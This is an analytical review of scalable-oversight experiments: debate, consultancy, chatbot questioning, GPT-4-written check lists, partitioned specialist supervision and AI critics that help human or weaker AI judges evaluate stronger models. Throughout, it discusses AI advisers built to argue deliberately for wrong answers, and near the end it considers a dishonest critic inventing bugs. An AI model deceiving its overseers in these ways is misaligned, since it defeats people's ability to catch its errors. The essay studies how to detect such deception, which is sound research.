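The two writers never answered each other, though such exchanges are arguably central to debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. The team also picked the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit.

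Judges may have ignored the arguments because half of them were misleading by design, and searching the full story for a name or a phrase worked better. Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 judges from the first experiment, and 21 said they had decided not to use the arguments, either from the start or after some had misled them.

The first experiment also offers a little evidence about ability. Judges who did well with only the story tended to do well with the arguments too (a correlation of 0.43), but this doesn't show that better readers gained more from the arguments.

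### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer hard QuALITY questions about stories they hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and two debaters who had read the story argued for one answer each. Most of the participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so debaters could misinterpret the story but couldn't pass off an invented line as part of it.

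After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask questions. The judge also decided when to end the debate and lost a few points for every extra round, which discouraged judges from continuing until they had seen most of the story. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. In consultancy, where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time, judges were right 74% of the time. Since half of the answers were wrong, discrimination was 68 points for debate and 48 for consultancy. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

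Michael and colleagues didn't measure judges' accuracy without help, but almost all judges began close to 50:50. The researchers put the ceiling at 92.5% because debaters who had read the story sometimes thought the official answer was debatable or wrong. If unaided accuracy is taken to be 50%, debate closed 80% of the gap to that ceiling and consultancy closed 56%.

The comparison wasn't fully randomized. The team added consultancy months after the debates began, and some participants had changed by then. The difference remained barely significant (*p* = 0.049) after adjustment for who was judging.

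Michael and colleagues saw little of the obfuscation that Barnes and Christiano had found in debates about physics, perhaps because a dispute about a short story usually depends on a few passages that a debater can quote.

### What one judge had to check

Michael and colleagues published a debate about *The Cool War*, a comic spy story, as an example of debate succeeding where consultancy failed. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold weapons to two Cubans. Debater A said he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B gave the wrong answer, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

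B quoted a line that looked decisive, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A quoted a later passage in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge leaned towards B, at 70%, and asked A to show that this Russian was Pashkov.

A found a line in which Pashkov gives his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat". The judge moved to 60% for A and asked how the framing had worked. A then quoted passages in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and another character reports that it was found. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A.

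So the judge had three small things to check:

- Is Pashkov the "fat little Russian"?
- Did he plant evidence against the Cubans?
- Does this explain the sale better than what he told them at the time?

Anyone who can read a short story can answer the first two from the quotes. The last is harder, because Pashkov could have sold the weapons for one reason and thought of framing the buyers afterwards, and no quote rules this out. The judge relied partly on a hunch about the story's twist and partly on B not having disputed any of A's evidence. This required judging how the steps combine, but that takes only familiarity with spy stories.

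Another judge got the same question with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the adviser mentioned the arrest but left out the planted invoice. After a long exchange, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

The second judge asked good questions but never saw the step that mattered. In the simple model of checking steps, an opponent raises *v*, the probability that the flaw appears in something the evaluator sees. Of the wrong consultancy judgments that Michael and colleagues analysed, 52% involved a judge who couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

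### Debates between language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one that another copy rated most persuasive. Software marked each quote as verified only if its words matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters.

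Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, although on a different set of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, so this probably isn't why Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Hiding the story or holding longer debates seem more likely reasons.

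| Experiment | Unaided | Model alone | Assisted | Expert | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, quotes only | about 67.2% | not tested | about 73.2% | 93.5% | 23% |
| Same, quotes and arguments | about 67.2% | not tested | about 70.6% | 93.5% | 13% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 74.8% (with quotes) | not tested | 72.2% | 93.5% | −14% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 50% (assumed) | not tested | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
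| Khan and colleagues, debate | 60% | 92.5% (with the story) | 88% | 89% | 97% |

The 97% is too high. Khan and colleagues didn't test human readers themselves but took the 89% from Pang and colleagues, whose readers chose among four answers rather than two. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly when the dataset was made, so they expected human readers to score above 89%. If human readers would actually score 95%, debate closed 80% of the gap, and if they would score 100%, it closed 70%.

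The paper's own data suggest that 89% is too low. When the researchers combined the votes of up to six debate judges, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. People who have read a story should be able to do at least as well as judges who have seen only a few quotes from it.

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it had the story, which is better than the human judges did with debate. A user who trusted the model would have done better to ask it directly. This doesn't count against debate, which is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the model. But it does mean that Khan and colleagues, unlike Bowman and colleagues, didn't show people and a model achieving more together than the model achieved alone.

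Persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human judges also did worse when weaker models debated. If this pattern continues, debate would improve as AI systems become more capable. Bad quotes from the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the human judges' mistakes in debate, and a better debater would presumably choose fewer bad quotes.

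*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later reported that debate also beat consultancy on factual claims, for all five types of human and AI judge that the researchers tested.

### What carries over to decomposition?

The objection is about people who see the steps of an AI's answer. In chat, Bowman and colleagues' participants chose their own questions instead, and in a debate each side looks for the parts of the case that hurt the other side. Good results with chat or debate therefore don't show that a list of steps written by an AI would work as well.

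Such a list is more like consultancy, because a single source chooses both the steps and the evidence. Consultancy closed roughly 60% of the gap in both Michael and colleagues' experiment and Khan and colleagues'. A list of steps would probably do better, since the adviser in those experiments tried to mislead the judge half of the time. But an overseer has to plan for an AI that does mislead, and consultancy was weakest when the adviser was misleading.

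The finding that does carry over is that people can often judge an answer from a tiny part of the material if someone has a reason to find the part that matters. Judges saw 3.5% of the story in a typical debate, which was enough for 84% accuracy, whereas a random 3.5% would have been close to useless.

The experiments also suggest that evidence helps judges more than argument does. Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from quotes but not from arguments. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges only quotes, they did better than when they had both quotes and arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. A step that an evaluator can compare with a trusted source is easier to judge than one that merely sounds reasonable.

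But access to a source isn't enough by itself. The fact-checkers in He et al. had Wikipedia passages to check against, and the AI's steps still made them less accurate. Perhaps they needed an opponent to point to the passage that proved the AI wrong.

It is also unclear what would replace the quotes in other fields. Khan and colleagues suggest experimental data for physics and simulators for mathematics, but they note that a model may know things it can't cite and no tool can easily verify. The judge would then again have only two plausible arguments to compare.

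### Readers without the text

Almost all of these judges could have answered the questions if they had read the story. The clearest evidence is that Michael and colleagues drew debaters and judges from the same pool of people. A student could be an "expert" debater on one story and a "non-expert" judge on the next, depending only on whether they had the text. The judges had whole-task competence but lacked information, and debate closed most of that gap.

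That is encouraging for an overworked expert, but it is much weaker evidence that quotes help a non-expert, because a judge has to understand a quote to benefit from it. If the dispute is over whether a trial used the right statistical test, a non-expert may not understand even an accurate quote from the methods section.

The main exception is Bowman and colleagues' MMLU task, where many participants really lacked knowledge. Help closed 50% to 55% of the gap there, though some of that may have come from pooling what the person and the chatbot each knew. I would not dismiss this result, but it is considerably weaker than the headline figures from QuALITY.

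Khan and colleagues also tested debate with a judge that was less capable than the debaters, rather than less informed. Two copies of GPT-4 debated questions from MMLU and other tests, and a weaker model, Claude 2, judged the debates. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than when it answered the questions itself. On QuALITY, where every AI judge lacked the story, debate's lead over consultancy was larger for more capable judges. This last result looks like expertise-dependent benefit, but it doesn't show which competence matters, since a more capable model is usually better at judging both whole answers and single steps.

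Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with stronger models and harder questions. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks later in 2024.

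## Do the gains hold when the judge lacks knowledge rather than the text?

Debate and chat helped people judge answers about stories they hadn't read. The gains were smaller in experiments on law, medicine, science and COVID-19, where judges could see everything relevant but didn't know enough to assess it. Even with the better kinds of help, non-experts were right only 58% to 74% of the time on questions with two possible answers. In the two experiments that measured the model's own accuracy, people would have done slightly better by simply believing the model.

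### AI judges with and without the text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations using AI models in place of human judges. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets, and four models, three of them weaker than the debaters, judged the debates. In three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

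When the article was hidden, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than alone, but all four were more accurate when they read the article than when they relied on debate. When nothing was hidden, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made the other two judges less accurate: Gemma 7B, the weakest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

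Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. That comparison favors debate, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted it completely would have scored 50%. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. Judges mostly accepted the adviser's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

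*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models, again with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

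Two of the successful pairings are some evidence against the objection's third premise, that judging steps takes much the same knowledge as judging the whole. The judges in these pairings could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles themselves, but when a critic pointed to a place where a solution contradicted the puzzle's examples, they could check it. Solving a puzzle is harder than judging a solution, so the low solve rates don't prove that the judges lacked whole-task competence. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less themselves once they had the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

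### Questioning a chatbot about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment much like that of Bowman and colleagues, but chose questions about which participants would know very little. Each of 192 online workers got four two-option questions. One was about contract law, one about the law of evidence and one about medicine. The fourth asked which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Participants answered, questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly.

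Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. The chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. They fell short of the chatbot even though the instructions recommended the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. On the questions the chatbot had got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but the result is plausible because an argument for the other answer is most useful when the model's preferred answer is wrong.

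Participants got the right answer 72 of the 192 times that the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer instead of its original one. Another 12 succeeded for uninteresting reasons, such as a lucky guess or a participant entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Noticing a contradiction takes no legal or medical training, but it wouldn't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

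### Is it better just to trust the model?

People often do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, the combination typically did worse than the AI.

Participants may still have contributed to oversight despite scoring below the chatbot's 75%, because copying its answers would have caught none of its errors. The reported figures imply that participants rejected 37.5% of the wrong answers and about 18% of the right ones, a difference of about 20 points. That difference may overstate how well they told right answers from wrong ones, since the chatbot sometimes argued for the right answer during the experiment.

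Out of every 100 chatbot answers, 25 were wrong. Participants caught about 9 of these but also rejected about 13 right answers, so their accuracy was four points below the chatbot's. An expert who then reviewed the 23 or so rejected answers would find about 9 errors, compared with about 6 in 23 answers chosen at random, so the participants' judgments would help her a little.

At these rates, overruling the model raises accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 32% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, someone who catches 37.5% of its errors can improve on its accuracy only by rejecting fewer than 2% of its right answers. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for the same person to improve on it. But an overseer needs to catch the model's errors, and simply trusting the model catches none of them.

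Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline for oversight experiments. They knew of no published experiment with human judges in which a method had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant. It is a good baseline if researchers also report how many errors people catch.

### Did earlier participants mostly defer?

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. They counted how many messages participants sent about each question in that experiment and in a replication with a stronger model.

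| Task | Messages when right | Messages when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

The differences are statistically significant on MMLU, the exam questions, but not on QuALITY, the story questions. On MMLU, participants did best when they asked the chatbot nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew the answers to and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

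By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the entire MMLU result. Participants scored 57.2% unaided on questions with four options. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest blindly, they knew about 43%. The chatbot also scored 57.2% when the researchers asked it the questions directly. Accepting its answer to the other 57% of questions would bring the total to about 76% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572), and participants actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because people can't always tell which answers they know, and the questions they can't answer are probably harder for the chatbot too.

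The strategy would have worked less well on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the whole story, but it would still have had some use, contrary to what Recchia and colleagues say. In five minutes of searching, people got 48.6% of the questions right, nearly twice what guessing would give. They could have kept the answers they found and accepted the chatbot's for the rest. The same calculation gives 72% for this approach, about five points less than participants scored, so real checking could explain slightly more of the score here.

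Difficulty could also explain the message counts, since hard questions may lead both to longer conversations and to more wrong answers. Someone might ask eight sensible questions about a hard problem and raise her chance of being right from 30% to 60%, but still do worse than on an easy problem that she solved at once. Long conversations would then be associated with wrong answers even though the conversations helped.

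The QuALITY results count somewhat against this explanation. Those questions also vary in difficulty, but conversations that ended in wrong answers weren't noticeably longer. However, people who haven't read a story may not be able to tell which questions about it are hard. Short conversations didn't predict success in Recchia and colleagues' experiment either. They would expect this if few participants knew any answers, but the rival explanation also predicts it if the questions all seemed equally hard.

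The two explanations overlap, because a question that someone can answer from memory is easy for that person. Researchers can't tell from message counts whether the conversations helped. To find out, they could compare conversations about the same question, or randomly limit some participants to one message. For now, the reanalysis is fairly good evidence that prior knowledge contributed to the MMLU result, but only weak evidence that questioning the chatbot was useless.

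### A list of things to check

Recchia and colleagues' main experiment came closer to decomposition. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.

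One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The steps GPT-4 listed were to look up both words, then check the phrase for "at the funeral" and the grammar of "can only". Someone who knows no Lojban can look up two words in a dictionary, so in a case like this, decomposition turns missing knowledge of the language into missing information that the judge can look up.

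But the lists didn't help overall. Participants with them scored 73%, and those who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the lists slightly lowered accuracy (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). For the second wave, the researchers added a bonus of $15 for almost every right answer and told participants they could research for longer. The disadvantage then disappeared, but people without lists still scored 74%. This suggests that effort wasn't the main thing they lacked, although the researchers changed other instructions too and few participants used the extra time.

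Poor questions are part of the explanation. For the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the listed questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every list contained at least one useful question, but participants had to recognize it and research it well enough to see the problem. Recchia and colleagues also tried an automated version, in which AI models split an answer into facts, checked each by web search and combined the results. It did no better than asking a model directly.

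After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people gave too much weight to evidence for the answer they had already seen. Growing more confident isn't always a mistake, since confirming a detail is some evidence for an answer. But if people had interpreted their research well, it should on average have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers.

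Ignorance could produce the same pattern without any bias. The person who wrote that comment also found the question hard to understand, and someone who can't tell whether a legal rule applies may reasonably defer to an AI that is usually right.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output and scored 73%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the person, GPT-4 or both would have been right on about 93% of questions. Yet people who had both GPT-4's answer and the web scored no higher than GPT-4 alone.

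Those ten people scored between 50% and 90%, a much wider spread than in the main experiment. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled everyone's score towards the AI's own, which would help weak participants and hold back strong ones, the opposite of expertise-dependent benefit. This is only weak evidence, because the group was tiny and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

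The main experiment's data could support a more direct test. Of the 116 participants, 10 had professional experience or advanced training in law and 16 in medicine. This experience didn't significantly predict accuracy, but the analysis counted legal experience even on questions about surgery and Lojban. It also didn't test whether experienced people gained more from the lists. A reanalysis could examine each subject area separately, although with so few experts it would detect only a large difference.

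### People who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Every participant judged one debate and couldn't look anything up. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

People started out doing worse than a coin toss because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit a mistaken general belief, and made sure that roughly half of the participants held that belief. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them. The false one was that it funded early research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will naturally choose the false statement.

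| General belief before the debate | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In debate, 19 of the 23 participants who changed their answer switched to the right one. In consultancy, which had 80 participants, only 16 of the 34 who changed their answer did so, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

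The final scores are less impressive. Getting 53 of 92 questions right is hard to distinguish from guessing, which would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. People who began with the false belief were still wrong more often than right.

The less-informed group gained more from debate than the better-informed group (24 points against 9). This is again the opposite of expertise-dependent benefit, but the difference of 16 points has a standard error of about 10. People who start at 20% also have much more room to improve.

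Combining judgments helped a little. Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate into threes, and accuracy after debate was 62.5% with a majority vote and 65.3% when confident judges got more weight. Discussing the debate with each other raised judges' confidence but not their accuracy. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

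In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but one who hasn't must decide which AI to believe, because the debate contained no verified quotes and the rules didn't allow a search. Debate can help people who know little about a subject if it leads to a fact they already know, but not every dispute has such a fact.

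### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment in which 68 participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were skeptical of it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

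Debate raised accuracy by 7 points both for participants with mainstream beliefs and for skeptics. The abstract reports the greatest improvement for mainstream participants because it compares debate with consultancy, which made them less accurate and skeptics more accurate. Mainstream participants were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while skeptics were only 4.7 points more accurate. The two groups were about equally good at judging the claims beforehand (64% and 62%), so comparing them provides little evidence on whether competent judges benefit more.

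When participants had started with the right answer and a single consultant argued against it, they gave it up about half of the time. Participants rejected the consultant's position 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right. These rates are almost the same as in Recchia and colleagues' chatbot experiment, even though the subject matter, participants and models were different. With debate, the gap between the two rejection rates was about 40 points, roughly twice as large.

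In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o had reference sources to cite and the participants didn't, so the experiment doesn't test missing knowledge alone. It falls somewhere between the science debates and the debates about hidden stories. Each participant also judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than 896 sessions with different people would.

### What carries over from missing text to missing knowledge

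Four experiments with human judges measured both debate and consultancy. The table shows how often judges were right.

| Experiment | What judges mainly lacked | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 88% | 78% | 10 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Sources and knowledge | 70% | 60% | 10 |
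| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge | 58% | 49% | 9 |

Debate's lead over a single adviser is nearly the same every time. This is partly coincidence, given how uncertain the last figure is, but it suggests that having an opponent helps whether the judge lacks the text or the knowledge. Overall accuracy doesn't carry over, since judges who lacked the story were wrong in 12% to 16% of debates, while judges who lacked knowledge of the science were wrong in 42%. The results with hidden stories are therefore a reasonable guide to which method works better, but not to how far anyone can trust a non-expert's verdict.

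Some of the drop may have other causes. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were experienced student debaters. Carro and colleagues' judges were online workers who read one short debate, and half of them had been chosen for holding a false belief. Kenton and colleagues gave the same judges both kinds of task and also found that debate helped more when the text was hidden, but their judges were AI models. An experiment with people could use legal questions that depend on the facts of a case. Some judges would know the law but not see the case file, and others would have the file but no legal training.

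Verified evidence is probably one reason for the difference. Judges of the story debates had verified quotes, and judges of the science debates had nothing similar. Access to sources can help even with specialist subjects. Ten people who had only a web search answered 73% of the questions on law, surgery and Lojban correctly. In the main part of that experiment, participants' first estimates were close to 50:50.

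None of these experiments shows that non-experts did badly because judging the steps takes the same knowledge as judging the whole answer. GPT-4's lists of questions come closest to testing this, but most of the questions that experts reviewed were unhelpful. The participants might have done much better with only the useful questions and a reliable source for each. However, someone would have to pick out those questions, and in this experiment that took an expert.

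## Can specialists, critics or AI judges supply the missing competence?

Nobody has to supervise an AI system alone. A company can divide the checking among specialists, have another AI look for flaws, or let an AI do most of the judging and call in people for the doubtful cases. The objection's fifth premise is that none of these methods makes up for the competence a non-expert lacks.

Any competence that human overseers lack has to come from somewhere else. Specialists contribute knowledge that people already have. An AI critic or judge might catch errors that no expert would notice, but people would then rely on a model whose work they can only partly check.

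### Specialists who each rule out one answer

A patient's illness might start in the heart, the lungs, the kidneys or the nerves. A cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but still be sure that it didn't start in the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use judgments like this one to estimate how often an AI is right on questions that no single expert could answer.

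Each specialist covers one of the possible answers. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the overseer the answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

If the specialists make no mistakes, a right answer never matches the ruled-out option. With *K* options, a wrong answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of the same *K* − 1 at random. The two therefore match with probability 1/(K − 1). If *A* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option, then

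1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose four specialists handle 400 questions with four options each. About 100 questions get a "yes" and 300 get a "no". If the AI avoided the ruled-out option on 270 of those 300, *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

A "no" carries much less information than a full answer. The standard error here is about 5 points, roughly twice what 300 known answers would give. To match the precision of known answers, the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, or nearly four times as many in this example. With K = 16 options and an AI accuracy of A = 20%, the overseer needs 71 times as many. Also using the 100 "yes" answers, with more weight on the more precise estimate, lowers the standard error in the example to about 3.4 points.

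Yin and colleagues tried this on several sets of exam questions. On the full MMLU-Pro set, the model's accuracy was 78.0%. Three estimates, each from 300 "no" answers, averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A sample of 300 known answers gave a much more precise estimate, with an estimated standard error of 2.4 points. Adding a large number of "no" answers to that sample reduced the estimated standard error to 1.8 points.

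They also used the "no" answers to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models. The systems it found beat hand-designed ones on three tests, although the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

No specialists took part, so the researchers used answer keys to work out what perfect specialists would have said. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether a real cardiologist can reliably rule out heart disease in a patient whose illness she can't identify.

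The method relies entirely on the specialists' competence, so it can extend oversight beyond what any one of them knows but not beyond what the group knows. No specialist has to be able to diagnose every patient, but between them they must already be able to recognize every right answer. If the AI diagnoses heart disease, for example, the cardiologist has to be able to confirm or reject that.

### Questions that fall between fields

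Some questions fall within more than one specialist's field. If a heart drug is damaging a patient's kidneys, the cardiologist and the kidney specialist might both say the problem is in their field, or both say it lies elsewhere. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fields can overlap and that experts can be biased or unsure, and they suggest adapting existing statistical methods to handle the resulting labels.

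The estimate is uninformative about questions that every specialist rejects. A randomly chosen specialist is then equally likely to rule out any of the four options, including the right one. Any AI's answer will match the ruled-out option a quarter of the time, so *q* is 0.75 and the formula gives an accuracy of 25%, whether the AI gets all such questions right or all of them wrong.

Suppose a fifth of the questions are like this, and the AI is right on 70% of the rest. The "no" answers then put its accuracy at about 59%. A second AI that does equally well within each field, but gets every question between fields wrong, would get the same 59%. An overseer couldn't tell the two apart, although the first may be far more useful for the problems human specialists find hardest.

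Yin and colleagues suggest applying the idea to software, where each engineer could rule out their own component as the source of a bug. That should work well if one component is broken. But two components can each work as intended and still fail together, and then every engineer would truthfully rule out their own. Someone therefore has to know how the components combine, which is the part of the objection's third premise that held up best.

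### Critics that name the flaw

An AI critic reads an answer and describes possible flaws in it. The evaluator then only has to check whether those flaws are real, rather than find them.

Two OpenAI projects made this a standard idea in oversight research. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues studied AI-written critiques of summaries, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in AI-written code. Elasky and colleagues cite both as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, though critics also report problems that don't exist. They add that larger models in the summary study wrote better critiques, but also answers that were harder to criticize. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

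Later critics can compete with experts in some fields. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long solutions to difficult problems, along with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. It measured how often models and experts named the actual error, rather than just noticing that something was wrong.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
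| Single sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Single sentences about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for the wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The expert figure for the medical exam comes from one clinician, while the surgery figure is a majority vote of three. This partly explains why the experts look so much better on surgery. Another AI model decided whether each description matched the experts' notes, and it may have favored descriptions written in its own style.

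Both models and experts did worst when an argument about a program reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Experts also disagreed about these arguments, so some of the failures may reflect unclear cases. The result still suggests that if a critic rejects a faulty program because of an imaginary bug, a reviewer may well accept the explanation. Next time, the critic could report an imaginary bug in a program that works.

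### Who gains from a critique?

These comparisons show what critics can find, but they don't measure how much critics help reviewers, because no reviewers used the critics. A clinician who identifies a third of the errors could gain a lot from a critic that identifies four fifths, because she has the training to check most of its criticisms, even if she would never have thought of them herself.

A layperson has even more to gain in principle, but can use only some of the criticisms. He can check whether an answer contradicts itself, misquotes a source or gets a sum wrong. If the criticism is that a drug is unsafe for patients with a certain kidney condition, he has to rely on the critic or look for a source he trusts.

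Qualified reviewers may well benefit more from critiques than laypeople do, but that would be because they can judge the criticism, which is step competence. An experiment could measure the difference by giving clinicians and laypeople the same critiques, some of them false.

Critics are the most promising of these remedies for extending oversight beyond what the best experts can do alone. Experts often recognize an error that they would not have found themselves, and a critic stronger than any expert could find many such errors. This approach fails when experts can't confirm an error even after the critic has pointed it out.

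### Weak AI judges with a strong critic

Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges give an example of this transfer of competence. A critic helped in three of their five pairings, and in those three the judge's score at telling right solutions from wrong ones ended up within 3 points of the critic's own.

In these pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly any more often. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it. On programming problems, a second adviser who defended its own solution did not have the same effect as a critic, so the gain didn't come just from using more computing power. All of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed at most 6% of verdicts.

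If the judge only becomes about as accurate as the critic, an overseer could skip the judge and accept the critic's verdict. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest. These critics were free to agree with a solution and weren't told to mislead anyone, so the experiments don't show how well a judge would resist a dishonest critic.

They do show which judges would be most exposed. In the successful pairings, judges worked things out for themselves in at least 90% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In one of the failed pairings, adding a critic cut that rate from 67–82% to 16–31%, and the judges mostly summarized what the critic had written. This pattern fits Carro and colleagues' finding that debate didn't help weaker AI models correct their judgments.

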